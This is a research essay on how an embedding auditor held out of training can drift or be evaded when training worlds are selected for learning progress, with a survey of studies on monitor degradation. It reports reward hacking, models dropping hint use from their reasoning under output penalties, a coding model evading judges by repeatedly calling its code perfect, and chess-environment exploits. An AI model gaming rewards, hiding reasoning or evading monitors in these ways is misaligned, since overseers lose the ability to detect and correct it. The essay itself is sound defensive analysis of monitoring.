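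The auditor has some protection that other proxies lack. If the encoder gives crowded apartments unusual embeddings, their typicality scores fall and they go to a reviewer. Extremal Goodhart threatens *M* only when selection moves worlds in a direction that the encoder discards or that the distance formula gives too little weight. *M* then has an ordinary value while *U* is extreme, whereas in the original definition the proxy itself is extreme.

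One remedy is to check the auditor on worlds that have already been selected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures it will guide, though not every proxy becomes harmful. For an auditor that guides nothing, the relevant pressure is the selection for *U*. A developer could have a robot push objects against the doors in some high-scoring apartments and see how often ordinary-looking ones fail.

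### When stronger selection stops helping

How far selection for *U* can safely go depends on how often *U* makes very large errors. In the bell-curve model, stricter selection always yields better worlds. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this result to cases where the error and the goal are correlated. For a high cutoff *t*, and provided that the goal varies more than the error,

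average *V* ≈ *t* × (Var(*V*) + Cov(*V*, *e*ᵤ)) / Var(*U*)

where Var is the variance. The average keeps rising with the cutoff. The correlation between *U* and *V* among the selected worlds shrinks toward zero, so *U* becomes useless for ranking the worlds that remain, but the selection as a whole still helps. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

The result can be very different for an error with a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but not extremely rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when the goal and the error both have light tails, a very high total most likely comes from a fairly large amount of each, but when the error has a much heavier tail, it most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary value of the goal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when such an error is independent of the goal,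 the average *V* above a very high cutoff is no better than with no selection.

Moderate selection may still help. In examples by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the goal first improved as selection became stricter and then fell back sharply to where it had started. They suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with heavy-tailed errors:

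smallest safe fraction = √(1/*r*² − 1)

Here *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the goal before selection. Under this rule, one should keep about the top half at a correlation of 0.9, which is normally considered excellent, and can keep the top 14% at 0.99. The rule comes from particular distributions and would be far too cautious for errors that follow a bell curve.

Selection can be worse than no selection if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, and the average value of the goal falls toward its minimum as the cutoff rises. Doubling the cutoff cuts that average to a quarter in one version and to an eighth in another where the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail alone does not guarantee safety. The faulty apartments have some of this structure, because both scores are too high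 precisely when the apartments are unsuitable.

All these theorems concern the score that somebody selects for, but the model with two errors extends them to the auditor. If *U* has heavy-tailed errors and *M* has independent ones, the average *M* will rise and fall with *V*, so a fall in *M* would be a useful warning that selection had gone too far. If *M* shares the errors of *U*, *M* will remain high while *V* declines. Whether an auditor can detect overly strict selection therefore depends more on the shared errors than on the tails.

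The choice of learning-progress score also matters. Learnability cannot exceed 0.25, while scores built from prediction errors have no fixed ceiling. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic outcome they describe, but the bound protects only against enormous errors. The earlier apartment with the jammed door, for example, still gets the maximum learnability score.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find in advance the point where optimizing a proxy breaks down, because nobody can write down the true goal and measure how far the proxy departs from it. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how strongly they optimize. Their argument is persuasive for a goal as broad as satisfying human preferences, but less so for a narrow question such as whether objects pass through doors, because a developer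 can test a sample of worlds at several levels of selection and see where the fault rate climbs. The argument still applies to faults nobody has thought of.

### Causal effects

An ordinary appearance used to be evidence that a training world was sound, because the same people produced both its appearance and its behavior. Someone who built a virtual kitchen by hand drew the cupboard door and also made it solid. A world model trained on video can reproduce the look of the door without making it solid. The typicality score then still measures how ordinary the world looks, but an ordinary look is much weaker evidence that the world is sound.

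A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that a proxy's errors are seldom independent noise, and gives a similar example. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world that contains mostly lifelike models of people. Software has the same problem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that tests accompany good code when careful programmers write both, but a language model can write passing tests without doing the careful work.

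This failure begins when developers replace hand-built worlds with generated ones, so it would occur even if they sampled worlds from the generator at random instead of selecting them. It can explain why the blind spot exists but not, on its own, why the blind spot grows.

Selection can make the problem worse if it changes the generator. Manheim and Garrabrant count a Goodhart effect as causal only when it comes from an intervention. Replaying worlds from a frozen generator only selects among existing cases, so it can produce regressional or extremal effects but not new causal ones. Editing worlds or retraining the generator is an intervention, so it can produce causal effects too.

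One of their examples fits two scores particularly well. A teacher gives students two tests whose scores are correlated. Training the students in test-taking skills changes one of the causes the scores share, which will probably lower the correlation. The example also suggests how a measure can become inflated when nobody aims at it. Even if the teacher cares only about the first test, students who have become better at taking tests will also do better on the second, without knowing any more about the subject.

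Something similar could happen when a developer retrains a world generator to raise *U*. The new generator might produce sharper images, which would help the robot find the mug and could raise its learning-progress scores. The sharper frames would also look more like the reference set. *M* would then rise because a cause it shares with *U* changed, even though the cupboard doors would be as permeable as before.

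The developer has to test the behavior that appearance used to indicate, because the generator has learned to reproduce the appearance and inspecting it more closely would help little. In the household example, that means pressing objects against doors, and in a mock shop, trying to refund the same order twice.

### The dispute over adversarial effects

The adversarial type requires an agent with a goal of its own. One version in the paper by Manheim and Garrabrant follows Campbell's law, the observation that people corrupt the indicators that others use to make decisions. A regulator and an agent each select by a score:

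regulator's score = regulator's goal + *X*

agent's score = agent's goal × *X*

*X* is a source of error in the regulator's score. If *X* averages zero, the agent's score doesn't correlate with the agent's goal across all cases. But the regulator selects cases with a high *X*, and among those the agent's score and goal rise together. The agent has made the regulator's selection serve the agent's goal, and someone who examined only the full set of cases might not notice.

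Learning-progress selection has no such agent, since neither the robot nor the replay program would gain from a mistake in the auditor's scores. Incidental drift is therefore not adversarial by this definition.

One objection to making the definition depend on agents is that the adversarial type then describes who is responsible, while the regressional and extremal types describe statistical relationships and the causal type describes how variables affect one another. Suppose one generator produces 300 blind-spot apartments by accident and another produces the same 300 on purpose. *U*, *M* and *V* are identical, and the robot learns the same bad habits from both sets, so a classification based on the data would treat them alike.

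Manheim and Garrabrant partly accept this, because they describe adversaries as working through the other three mechanisms. An agent can enlarge the errors, push cases into an unfamiliar region, or change the causal structure. The agent's intent therefore doesn't add a fourth kind of statistical failure.

An adversary searches for faults that the auditor misses, while incidental drift produces them only if worlds with those faults happen to score well. An adversary also adapts to repairs. Suppose the developer adds a test of door contact that detects 80% of the 300 faulty apartments. If the faults arose by accident, about 60 remain undetected, and nothing pushes the generator to replace the other 240 with apartments whose faults are harder to detect. A deliberate adversary could switch to faults in drawers or floors and soon have 300 undetected apartments again.

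This reply is largely right, but it gives too much weight to intent. Selection can also adapt to a repaired test if that test affects which worlds are kept. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that selection can exploit a scorer's error even when the optimizer does not understand the defect. If the developer discards every apartment that fails the contact test and retrains the generator on the rest, the generator will shift toward faults that pass, even if no agent plans it.

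The more useful distinction is whether the worlds depend on the auditor. Under incidental drift, replacing the auditor with a different one would not change which worlds the generator produces or which ones the developer selects. It would change them under adversarial pressure, or if selection used the auditor's output. This criterion keeps the important part of the reply and answers the objection, because it doesn't require deciding what a generator intends.

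### A generator that knows about the audit

A language model that writes training worlds is a borderline case, because its training data or prompt may contain information about embedding auditors. Suppose the prompt includes a description of an auditor that will compare each world with hand-built examples, while selection and reward still depend only on learning progress. The worlds may then depend on the auditor even though its score is not a training signal.

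The effect could occur without any intent to deceive the auditor. The language model may treat the mention of an auditor as a sign that the developer wants conventional scenes. It might then write tidier kitchens without checking the code that controls contact between objects, which would raise typicality but not suitability. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal Goodhart effect in which somebody sets the proxy directly and leaves the goal unchanged.

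The adversarial type would apply if a faulty world served some goal of the language model, and the model made that world look ordinary to keep reviewers away. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment that makes part of this plausible. Reasoning models playing against a chess program often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they judged the opponent too strong to beat legally. But those models were directly instructed to win, and a generator that gains nothing from passing the audit has much less reason to look for flaws in the audit.

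Developers may find it hard to tell a misread hint from concealment, since the worlds could look the same. Both differ from incidental drift, and the first remedy for both is to leave any mention of the auditor out of the generator's prompt and give the generator no access to the auditor's encoder, threshold or reference set. This secrecy is weaker protection against a capable language model, which could guess that a developer uses a common encoder such as CLIP.

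### Predictions and remedies

More than one type can affect the same auditor. The faulty apartments, for example, could involve both a causal gap that was there from the start and shared errors that selection makes more common. The predictions below assume that the developer has measured the true suitability of a sample of worlds by testing how they behave.

| Type | What it predicts for the auditor | Remedy that fits |
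|---|---|---|
| Regressional, independent errors | Typicality is right on average but separates the selected worlds less well | A more accurate auditor; the average needs no correction |
| Regressional, shared errors | Among equally suitable worlds, selected ones get higher typicality scores than rejected ones | Separate episodes for the two scores, and a check that uses a different kind of evidence |
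| Extremal | The auditor works under mild selection and fails as selection becomes stricter | Calibration on selected worlds, weaker selection, and more randomly chosen worlds |
| Causal | The auditor does worse on generated worlds than on hand-built ones, even without selection, and may get worse when the generator changes | Direct tests of behavior, repeated after each change to the generator |
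| Adversarial | Faults move to whatever the auditor misses after each repair, and the worlds change when the generator learns about the auditor | No access to the auditor or its details, and checks that the generator cannot predict |

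## Experiments on monitors that were never trained against

Testing these predictions requires selecting worlds for learning progress without using the auditor's scores in training. No published experiment appears to have done this with generated worlds and an embedding auditor. The closest evidence comes from monitors of language models, which can lose accuracy even when nobody trains a model to fool them, and from systems in which one language model writes questions for another.

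### Frozen probes on updated models

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A developer might train a probe to recognize harmful requests and keep using it unchanged as the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether such frozen probes still work.

Duan trained probes on two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to recognize harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or unsafe prompts among similar safe ones (the refusal probe). Each probe had five versions at each of six depths in the model. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways, which gave 2,520 test cells, each pairing one probe with one update. The test prompts were the same before and after the updates, so any change in AUROC had to come from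 the model.

Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned it, training it further on new examples. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost at least 0.05 | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
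|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The task also made a large difference. The last column gives the change in the share of positive examples a probe detects at a 5% false positive rate.

| Probe | Cells that lost at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in catch rate |
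|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −6.9 points |
| Refusal | 7.9% | −0.005 | −1.7 points |

The catch rate can fall much more than AUROC does, and it matters more to anyone who reviews only flagged cases. Duan suggests that the personal-information probe was fragile because it has to detect a fine detail in otherwise similar text. Some of the fine-tuning also retrained the models on how to handle personal information, which may have contributed.

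The models had usually kept the information that the probes needed. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC in 42 cells. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map *A* from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe *h* to the mapped activations:

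repaired score = *h*(*A* × new activations)

In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of what it had lost or ended above 0.70. But the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports similar drift during continued training, and a map fitted without labels restored the probes in all nine cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a model's internal features also shift during reinforcement learning. It tracked which features in a fixed dictionary were active, and their overlap with the original set fell from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest drift near the output was more than four times the largest in the early layers.

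An auditor built on a frozen copy of CLIP or DINOv2 avoids this problem, because a given world gets the same embedding throughout training. The problem would return if the developer embedded worlds with the agent's own network, which changes as the agent learns. That choice has some appeal because the agent's features reflect what matters for acting, but the developer would have to embed the reference set again after each update or use the reference worlds as the unlabeled examples for Duan's repair.

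### Probes that compare examples with anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes less dependent on one model's internals. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new example by its distance from every anchor:

description of *x* = (angle to anchor 1, angle to anchor 2, …, angle to anchor *k*)

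A probe trained on these descriptions can work on a different model, because the list has the same length and order in both. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Transfer failed in one case, where probes for correct math answers scored 0.524 on a new model. A probe trained directly on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present but the old probe did not detect it. A developer who replaces an auditor's encoder should therefore test the auditor again, even if the new encoder is better.

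Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test by fine-tuning two models on examples of refusal. In the smaller model, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.033 to 0.042. In the larger model, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 and the six-layer anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. Anchored probes that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in the larger model, so the anchors alone do not explain why the six-layer probes lost less.

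Like an embedding auditor, an anchored probe measures distances to a set of examples, but it keeps all the distances instead of reducing them to a single number. The very bright and very dark apartments in the earlier example got the same typicality score, but their full lists of distances easily tell them apart. The bright apartment is at a distance of 1 from the two bright references and about 6.1 from the two dark ones, and the dark apartment has the reverse. Keeping the list could help a developer notice a shift from one kind of ordinary world to another, although it would not recover anything the encoder had discarded.

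### Failures with no change to the model

A probe can also fail when the content changes but the model doesn't. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would get a math problem right. When the probes were moved from MATH, a collection of competition problems, to the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the ordinary probes' scores fell from 0.779 to 0.630. The anchored probes' scores fell less, from 0.818 to 0.753.

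Tests of deception probes on five small open models found a larger failure. The probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. Across 30 tests on other datasets, they averaged 0.468, which is about chance.

The researchers caused these shifts abruptly by replacing one dataset with another, whereas selection would normally change training worlds gradually. Probes trained on labels can also rely on clues peculiar to their training data. An embedding auditor has no labels to learn such clues from, but it has an equivalent weakness when its reference set no longer resembles the worlds the generator makes.

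Distance from the reference examples can sometimes indicate that a probe will transfer poorly, provided the encoder captures the shift in the data. Bakker and Louizos found that real chatbot conversations lay farther from the reference examples when those examples came from a curated set of safety prompts, and that probes transferred poorly from the curated prompts to the real conversations.

### Penalties on outputs that changed the reasoning

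Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a separate monitor can read it. A developer who wants to keep that monitor held out might penalize only the final output. Researchers tested whether this leaves the reasoning unaffected. They rewarded models for completing a task and subtracted a penalty when the output had a certain feature, but they never scored the reasoning. The reasoning changed anyway, for two reasons:

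- **Shared weights.** The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so training it to omit something from one can make it omit the same thing from the other.
- **Order.** The reasoning comes first and influences the output. Reasoning that avoids the penalized feature makes a clean output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning.

The researchers ran three tests and averaged ten runs for each result. In one test, a model had to submit an answer through a Python script that also contained the correct answer. The researchers randomized the answers, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the script. When they penalized outputs that mentioned reading the script, the model kept submitting correct answers, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often.

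In another test, researchers gave a model questions with randomized answers and a hint that revealed the answer. When they penalized outputs that mentioned the hint, the model mentioned it much less in its reasoning but kept using it.

In the last test, researchers asked a model to factor the derivative of a polynomial and penalized outputs that contained the derivative written out in full. The full derivative disappeared from the reasoning too. A reader objected that the model was not hiding anything, because it had stopped writing out the derivative, which was the penalized behavior. The researchers agreed that this test shows a large change in reasoning but not concealment.

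They also tried two remedies. One uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, and the other removes the part of the training update that reinforces reasoning for leading to clean outputs. Together, the two remedies prevented the effect in the script test and restored most of the full derivatives in the polynomial test. In the hint test, the remedies reduced the reward almost to zero.

Learning-progress selection does not penalize any feature of a world's appearance, so these tests do not show that it would change what an auditor reads. Both causes can still operate with any reward, but only if a developer retrains the generator. Suppose a language model writes a description of a mock shop and then the shop's code, the developer rewards the model for the learning-progress score, and the auditor embeds only the description. Training will reinforce the descriptions that tend to precede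 high-scoring code. If those are mostly conventional, the shops will look more typical, even though nobody scored the descriptions and the code may be no better.

### Held-out monitors of a coding model

A separate group of researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on programming tasks that rewarded it for passing a public test. The model could cheat by writing the expected result directly into its program. In most runs, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward based on one monitor's suspicion score for the model's work. Other monitors scored the same work without affecting training.

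Four of the monitors were language-model judges. Two used a weak judge with an initial AUROC of 0.9, and two used a strong judge at 0.99. In each pair, one monitor read both the reasoning and the program, and the other read only the program. The remaining two monitors were probes that processed the coding model's text through a frozen copy of the original model. Changes inside the coding model could not affect these probes, so any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in the text. The same is true of an embedding auditor with a fixed encoder.

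The most relevant result comes from the control runs, which had no monitor penalty. Most monitors still became slightly worse at separating cheating from honest work, and the researchers think this was probably because the content changed as the model cheated more. This resembles incidental drift, since a reward that did not involve the monitors changed what they had to classify. However, the result covers only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The reward also directly favored the behavior that the monitors were meant to detect, which learning-progress selection does not necessarily do.

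The researchers distinguished between evading a monitor and degrading it. A model evades a monitor when its cheating looks less suspicious than before. It degrades the monitor when cheating and honest work become harder to tell apart, which they measured by

*d*′ = (average suspicion of cheating − average suspicion of honest work) / standard deviation

The table uses made-up figures to apply this to an embedding auditor. A world's suspicion score is its distance from the reference set. The scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the flagging threshold stays at 1.64.

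| | Average score, sound worlds | Average score, faulty worlds | *d*′ | Sound worlds flagged | Faulty worlds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5% | 91% |
| Evaded but not degraded | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.01% | 26% |
| Degraded but not evaded | 2 | 3 | 1 | 64% | 91% |

In the second row, the auditor separates sound worlds from faulty ones as well as before, but most faulty worlds now pass. Lowering the threshold until the auditor again flags 5% of sound worlds would restore the 91% catch rate. In the third row, no threshold can restore the original performance. The coding experiments suggest that evasion is more common than degradation, though the researchers were unsure how seriously to take that finding.

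One run shows that a monitor can degrade even if it still rates cheating as suspicious. The researchers penalized the model using the weak judge that read its reasoning, and the model began to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weak judges stopped rating the cheating as suspicious. The strong judge that read the reasoning still did, but it also began to rate honest programs as suspicious, because the model praised those in the same way. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Both probes ended up rating everything as suspicious and could no longer distinguish cheating from honest programs.

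Training sometimes had the opposite effect. Compared with the control runs, penalizing the model with a strong judge made most of the other monitors better at separating cheating from honest work. Penalizing it with a probe hurt all the language-model judges, possibly more than it hurt the other probe. The researchers could not have predicted the direction of these effects.

The experiments used one starting model, one set of tasks and a few dozen runs, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. The model also rarely fooled the strong judges. The results for particular pairs of monitors are therefore weak evidence, but the experiments do show that a monitor can get worse or better without being used in training.

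### Generated questions selected for difficulty

Better evidence about selection comes from R-Zero, a system in which one language model writes math questions and another learns to solve them. There is no answer key. The solver tries each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If *s* is the share of attempts that give that answer, the question writer's reward for difficulty is

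reward = min(*s*, 1 − *s*)

Like learnability, this peaks at 0.5. The solver then trains only on questions where *s* is between 0.3 and 0.8.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger language model judge whether they were well posed. The share of invalid questions grew as training continued. The filter made this worse, because invalid questions passed it more often than valid ones. By the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions that passed were valid. The filter keeps questions on which the solver's answers agree moderately. Invalid questions probably pass more often because the solver's answers scatter when a question has no correct answer, whereas its answers to easy valid questions are nearly unanimous, so the filter removes those questions.

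The paper also compared two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both had the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 questions were invalid in one set and had been repaired in the other. The comparison indicated that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline in later rounds.

This is the closest thing to a demonstration of incidental drift. A difficulty score made a hidden fault more common, even though no part of the system was optimized to evade an auditor. But the paper did not test whether an auditor would miss the fault. A text encoder might well rate a question with one wrong number as typical, because its wording can be almost the same as that of a valid question.

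Faults can also increase while the solver is still improving. *VisPlay* (2025) trains a similar pair of models on questions about images. Over three rounds, the estimated accuracy of its labels fell from 72% to 61%, while the solver's accuracy on questions from the first round rose from 44% to 49%. *VisPlay* attributes the drop in label accuracy to harder questions. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), R-Zero's label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%.

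Embeddings did reveal a different problem in R-Zero. R-Zero penalizes the question writer when its wording overlaps with other questions in the same batch. This penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each question into a short program that would solve it, with generic variable names, and then embedded the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can produce nearly the same program as one about cars and wheels. By this measure, repetition was rising. The share of new questions that a separate language-model judge found equivalent to earlier ones also rose, from 71% to 84%.

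Here the measure used in the reward was misleading, but both measures outside it remained informative. The embedding worked because it represented how to solve a question instead of how the question was worded. A developer might similarly embed a record of what the robot did in each apartment instead of still frames.

*OpenSIR* (2025) comes closer to an embedding auditor, because it mapped the embeddings of generated math problems alongside those of two standard collections. The generated problems spread into areas that neither collection covered when diversity was rewarded, and formed a tighter cluster when it was not. This fits the expectation that rewarding novelty makes generated material look less typical. But the map did not show which problems had wrong labels. At one setting, about 30% of the labels disagreed with reference answers, yet models trained this way still did better than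 models trained on human-annotated examples, so a fault that an auditor misses is not always harmful.

### What carries over to generated worlds

The experiments differ in whether the monitor or the content changed, and in whether training included anything related to safety.

| Experiment | Did the monitor's encoder or judge change? | Did the content change? | Safety-related training |
|---|---|---|---|
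| Duan's frozen probes | Yes | No | Some updates used refusal or privacy data |
| Math probes moved to GSM8K | No | Yes | None |
| Penalties on outputs | No | Yes | Penalty on the output |
| Coding model with a penalty | No | Yes | Penalty from one monitor |
| Coding model, control runs | No | Slightly | None |
| R-Zero's questions | No | Yes | None |
| Embedding auditor with a fixed encoder | No | Yes | None |

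Duan's failure rates of 43% to 54% should not be applied to an embedding auditor with a fixed encoder, because Duan kept the content the same and changed the network that the monitor reads, whereas selection for learning progress changes the content and leaves the encoder as it was. The math probes, the control runs and R-Zero are closer matches, but they give no common figure for the size of the effect. The size probably depends on how much the content changes, and selected training worlds can change a great deal.

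The runs with penalties probably also exaggerate the risk, because learning-progress selection does not push worlds away from whatever the auditor looks for. Pressure unrelated to safety can still matter. For instance, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) includes experiments on making a model's reasoning easier to monitor again after training that compressed it.

Another difference is that these monitors worked well at the start. The coding judges began at 0.9 or better, and Duan excluded any probe below 0.75, so all of them could become less accurate. An embedding auditor may be unable to detect a permeable cupboard door from the start. If so, it will miss more of these faults only if faulty apartments become more common. Among these experiments, only R-Zero shows selection for difficulty making faults more common, and it used math questions.

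Research on training worlds has studied the shift in content without an auditor. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) warns that an adaptive curriculum can distort how often chance features of a world appear. If the robot cannot see which of two drawers holds the mug, and selection favors worlds where the mug is in the left one, the robot may learn to search the wrong drawer first in real homes. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) treats this shift as a source of instability separate from the changes caused by the agent's own learning.

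*POSEIDON* (2026) turns code repositories into training environments for scientific agents, and it describes the kind of independent check that a test of drift would need. People examined a random sample of 600 environments, balanced across disciplines, task types and difficulty levels, without seeing the automatic verifier's scores or explanations. All 600 had already passed that verifier, so the audit can estimate how many faults remained in the finished collection but not whether selection had made faults more or less common.

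## When a monitor really is kept out of training

The automatic verifier in *POSEIDON* helped decide which environments the human reviewers saw. Even an embedding auditor that is meant to be held out of training can shape a set of training worlds in a similar way, because developers usually run an audit to act on the results.

Their actions can bring the auditor's score into selection even if no training code reads it. Four routes seem likely, listed roughly from strongest to weakest:

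1. The developer discards the worlds that the auditor flags.
2. The developer uses the audit to choose between settings or checkpoints (saved versions of the generator).
3. Engineers change the generator until the audit report looks normal.
4. The developer refits the reference set on recent worlds, so that gradual change becomes the new normal.

The order reflects how many decisions depend directly on the auditor's output. The order could change in practice, because an engineer who makes fifty small adjustments may exert more pressure than a developer who discards flagged worlds once.

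### Discarding flagged worlds

The auditor is supposed to send flagged worlds to a person, but a busy developer might delete them instead. In the earlier example of 10,000 apartments, 400 are faulty, and the auditor flags 100 of those along with 480 sound ones. Deleting all 580 leaves 9,420 apartments, of which 300 are faulty. The share of faulty apartments falls from 4% to 3.2%, but the blind-spot share rises from 3% to 3.2% because the same 300 apartments are now part of a smaller set.

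The effect can build up if the developer retrains the generator on the remaining worlds. Suppose that in every round the auditor flags 1% of the apartments with permeable doors and 5% of all others. The odds of a permeable door then grow by about 4% per round (0.99/0.95). After 20 rounds, the share of such apartments would rise from 3% to 6.6%, even if learning progress did not favor them. This growth is much slower than the 25% per round in the earlier example, but it does not depend on the robot's skill, whereas the earlier advantage should fade as the robot masters the trick.

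Discarding flagged material may also achieve less than the developer hopes. In a test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student language model learned from a teacher's guidance on text the student had written. Before each update, an automatic judge removed the outputs it rated as incoherent or misaligned, which were 15% to 20% of the total. The student still became about as misaligned as it did without the filter.

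| Student model | Misalignment rate with the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo | 33.8% | 34.4% |

The outputs that the judge accepted apparently also carried the teacher's influence. The comparison with training worlds is loose, because a permeable door in one apartment doesn't affect the solid doors in others. The comparison is closer if the generator makes every surface a little too soft and the auditor flags only the worst cases.

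### Choosing between checkpoints and settings

A developer can leave individual worlds alone and still use the audit to choose a generator. Suppose one generator produces the apartments above, and the auditor flags 5.8% of its output. A second generator makes twice as many faulty apartments, but they look more ordinary. The auditor flags 10% of its faulty apartments and 2% of its sound ones, or 2.6% of its output. A developer who wants fewer flags will pick the second generator, and the blind-spot share will be 7.2% instead of 3%.

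Choosing by the audit still helps on average if the auditor's reports track real quality at all. Suppose the reports on ten checkpoints follow a bell curve, with half of their variance due to real differences in quality and half to the auditor's errors. The best report will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and half of that advantage will be real. With a hundred checkpoints, the advantage grows to about 2.5 standard deviations, and half of it will still be real.

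### Resampling compared with training

In 2025, an AI safety researcher argued that using a detector to validate finished systems is fundamentally different from training against it. The argument concerns AI systems that may or may not be aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned system. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems and 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones:

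chance that a passing system is aligned = 9 / (9 + 9) = 50%

A developer who throws away each failure and tries another random idea will therefore end up with an aligned system half the time, after five or six attempts on average.

Now suppose the developer instead trains the system with a penalty for failing the test. The argument assumes that any misaligned system that fails needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass. Training will probably find that change, and the chance of an aligned system will stay near 10%. This figure is less certain than the 50%, which follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, because nobody can predict exactly what path training will take.

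The researcher compares this to giving a fortune to someone who speaks French. If the donor stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, those who can will mostly be real French speakers, but if the donor advertises the prize on a poster, they will mostly be people who looked up the translation.

One way to keep the auditor out of training is to train several world generators independently, audit each one at the end, and discard those that fail. Rewarding a generator for high typicality scores would make the auditor part of training.

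### Objections to the resampling argument

The 50% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, but one developer's ideas tend to have a lot in common. Generators trained on the same video, for example, might all make permeable doors. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first system passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If two fail and the third passes, the chance is only about 1%, because the two failures are strong evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps going until something passes will have an aligned system just 10% of the time.

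Developers also tend to base their next attempt on what scored well, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. The researcher concedes this but points out that people have long used validation data this way in machine learning, and that overfitting to it is much less of a problem than overfitting to training data. This reply is fair for a handful of attempts but weaker for an automated search that runs the audit thousands of times.

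Another objection is that the starting figures are too optimistic. If only 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. The researcher accepts the arithmetic and suggests that a few independent tests might together be as good as one strong test. Passing five such tests would raise the chance to 24%, but only if the tests' errors are independent, and errors by different auditors often aren't.

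A published response challenges the idea that leaving a test out of training keeps it uncontaminated. Training objectives already correlate with most tests of alignment, and there is nothing special about the amount of correlation they happen to start with. The response puts the question in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned)

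Training on the test may worsen the last factor but improve the odds before the test. If this training raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% and made the test worthless, a passing system would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is better than resampling. The response recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad. It does not conclude that developers should always train on their tests.

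Existing correlations matter for learning-progress scores too. As the earlier calculation showed, a weak correlation with typicality can lower the auditor's catch rate even if nobody uses the auditor to choose anything.

### Changing the generator until the report looks normal

An engineer who sees too many flags will probably change something and run the audit again. Repeating this is closer to training than to resampling, because each version starts from the last one and a small change may be enough to pass the audit.

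Suppose the auditor flags apartments in which a mug has sunk halfway into the counter. The engineer could correct the physics of contact between objects, which would also make the cupboard doors solid, or add a rule that lifts any sunken mug back to the surface before the auditor receives its frames. Both changes remove the flags, but the second leaves the doors permeable and hides the only visible sign of the problem. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes a similar risk with AI models. If developers select against the reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) that they observe, they may only push the model toward kinds that are harder to notice.

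In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Google as calling monitor signals "a valuable flywheel for our hardening efforts," which include making training environments harder to exploit. Google also says it avoids using monitor outputs as a training signal. This policy is sensible, since leaving a known flaw in an environment just to keep a monitor untouched would be absurd. But the monitors still influence what the models train on, because engineers use their signals to change the environments.

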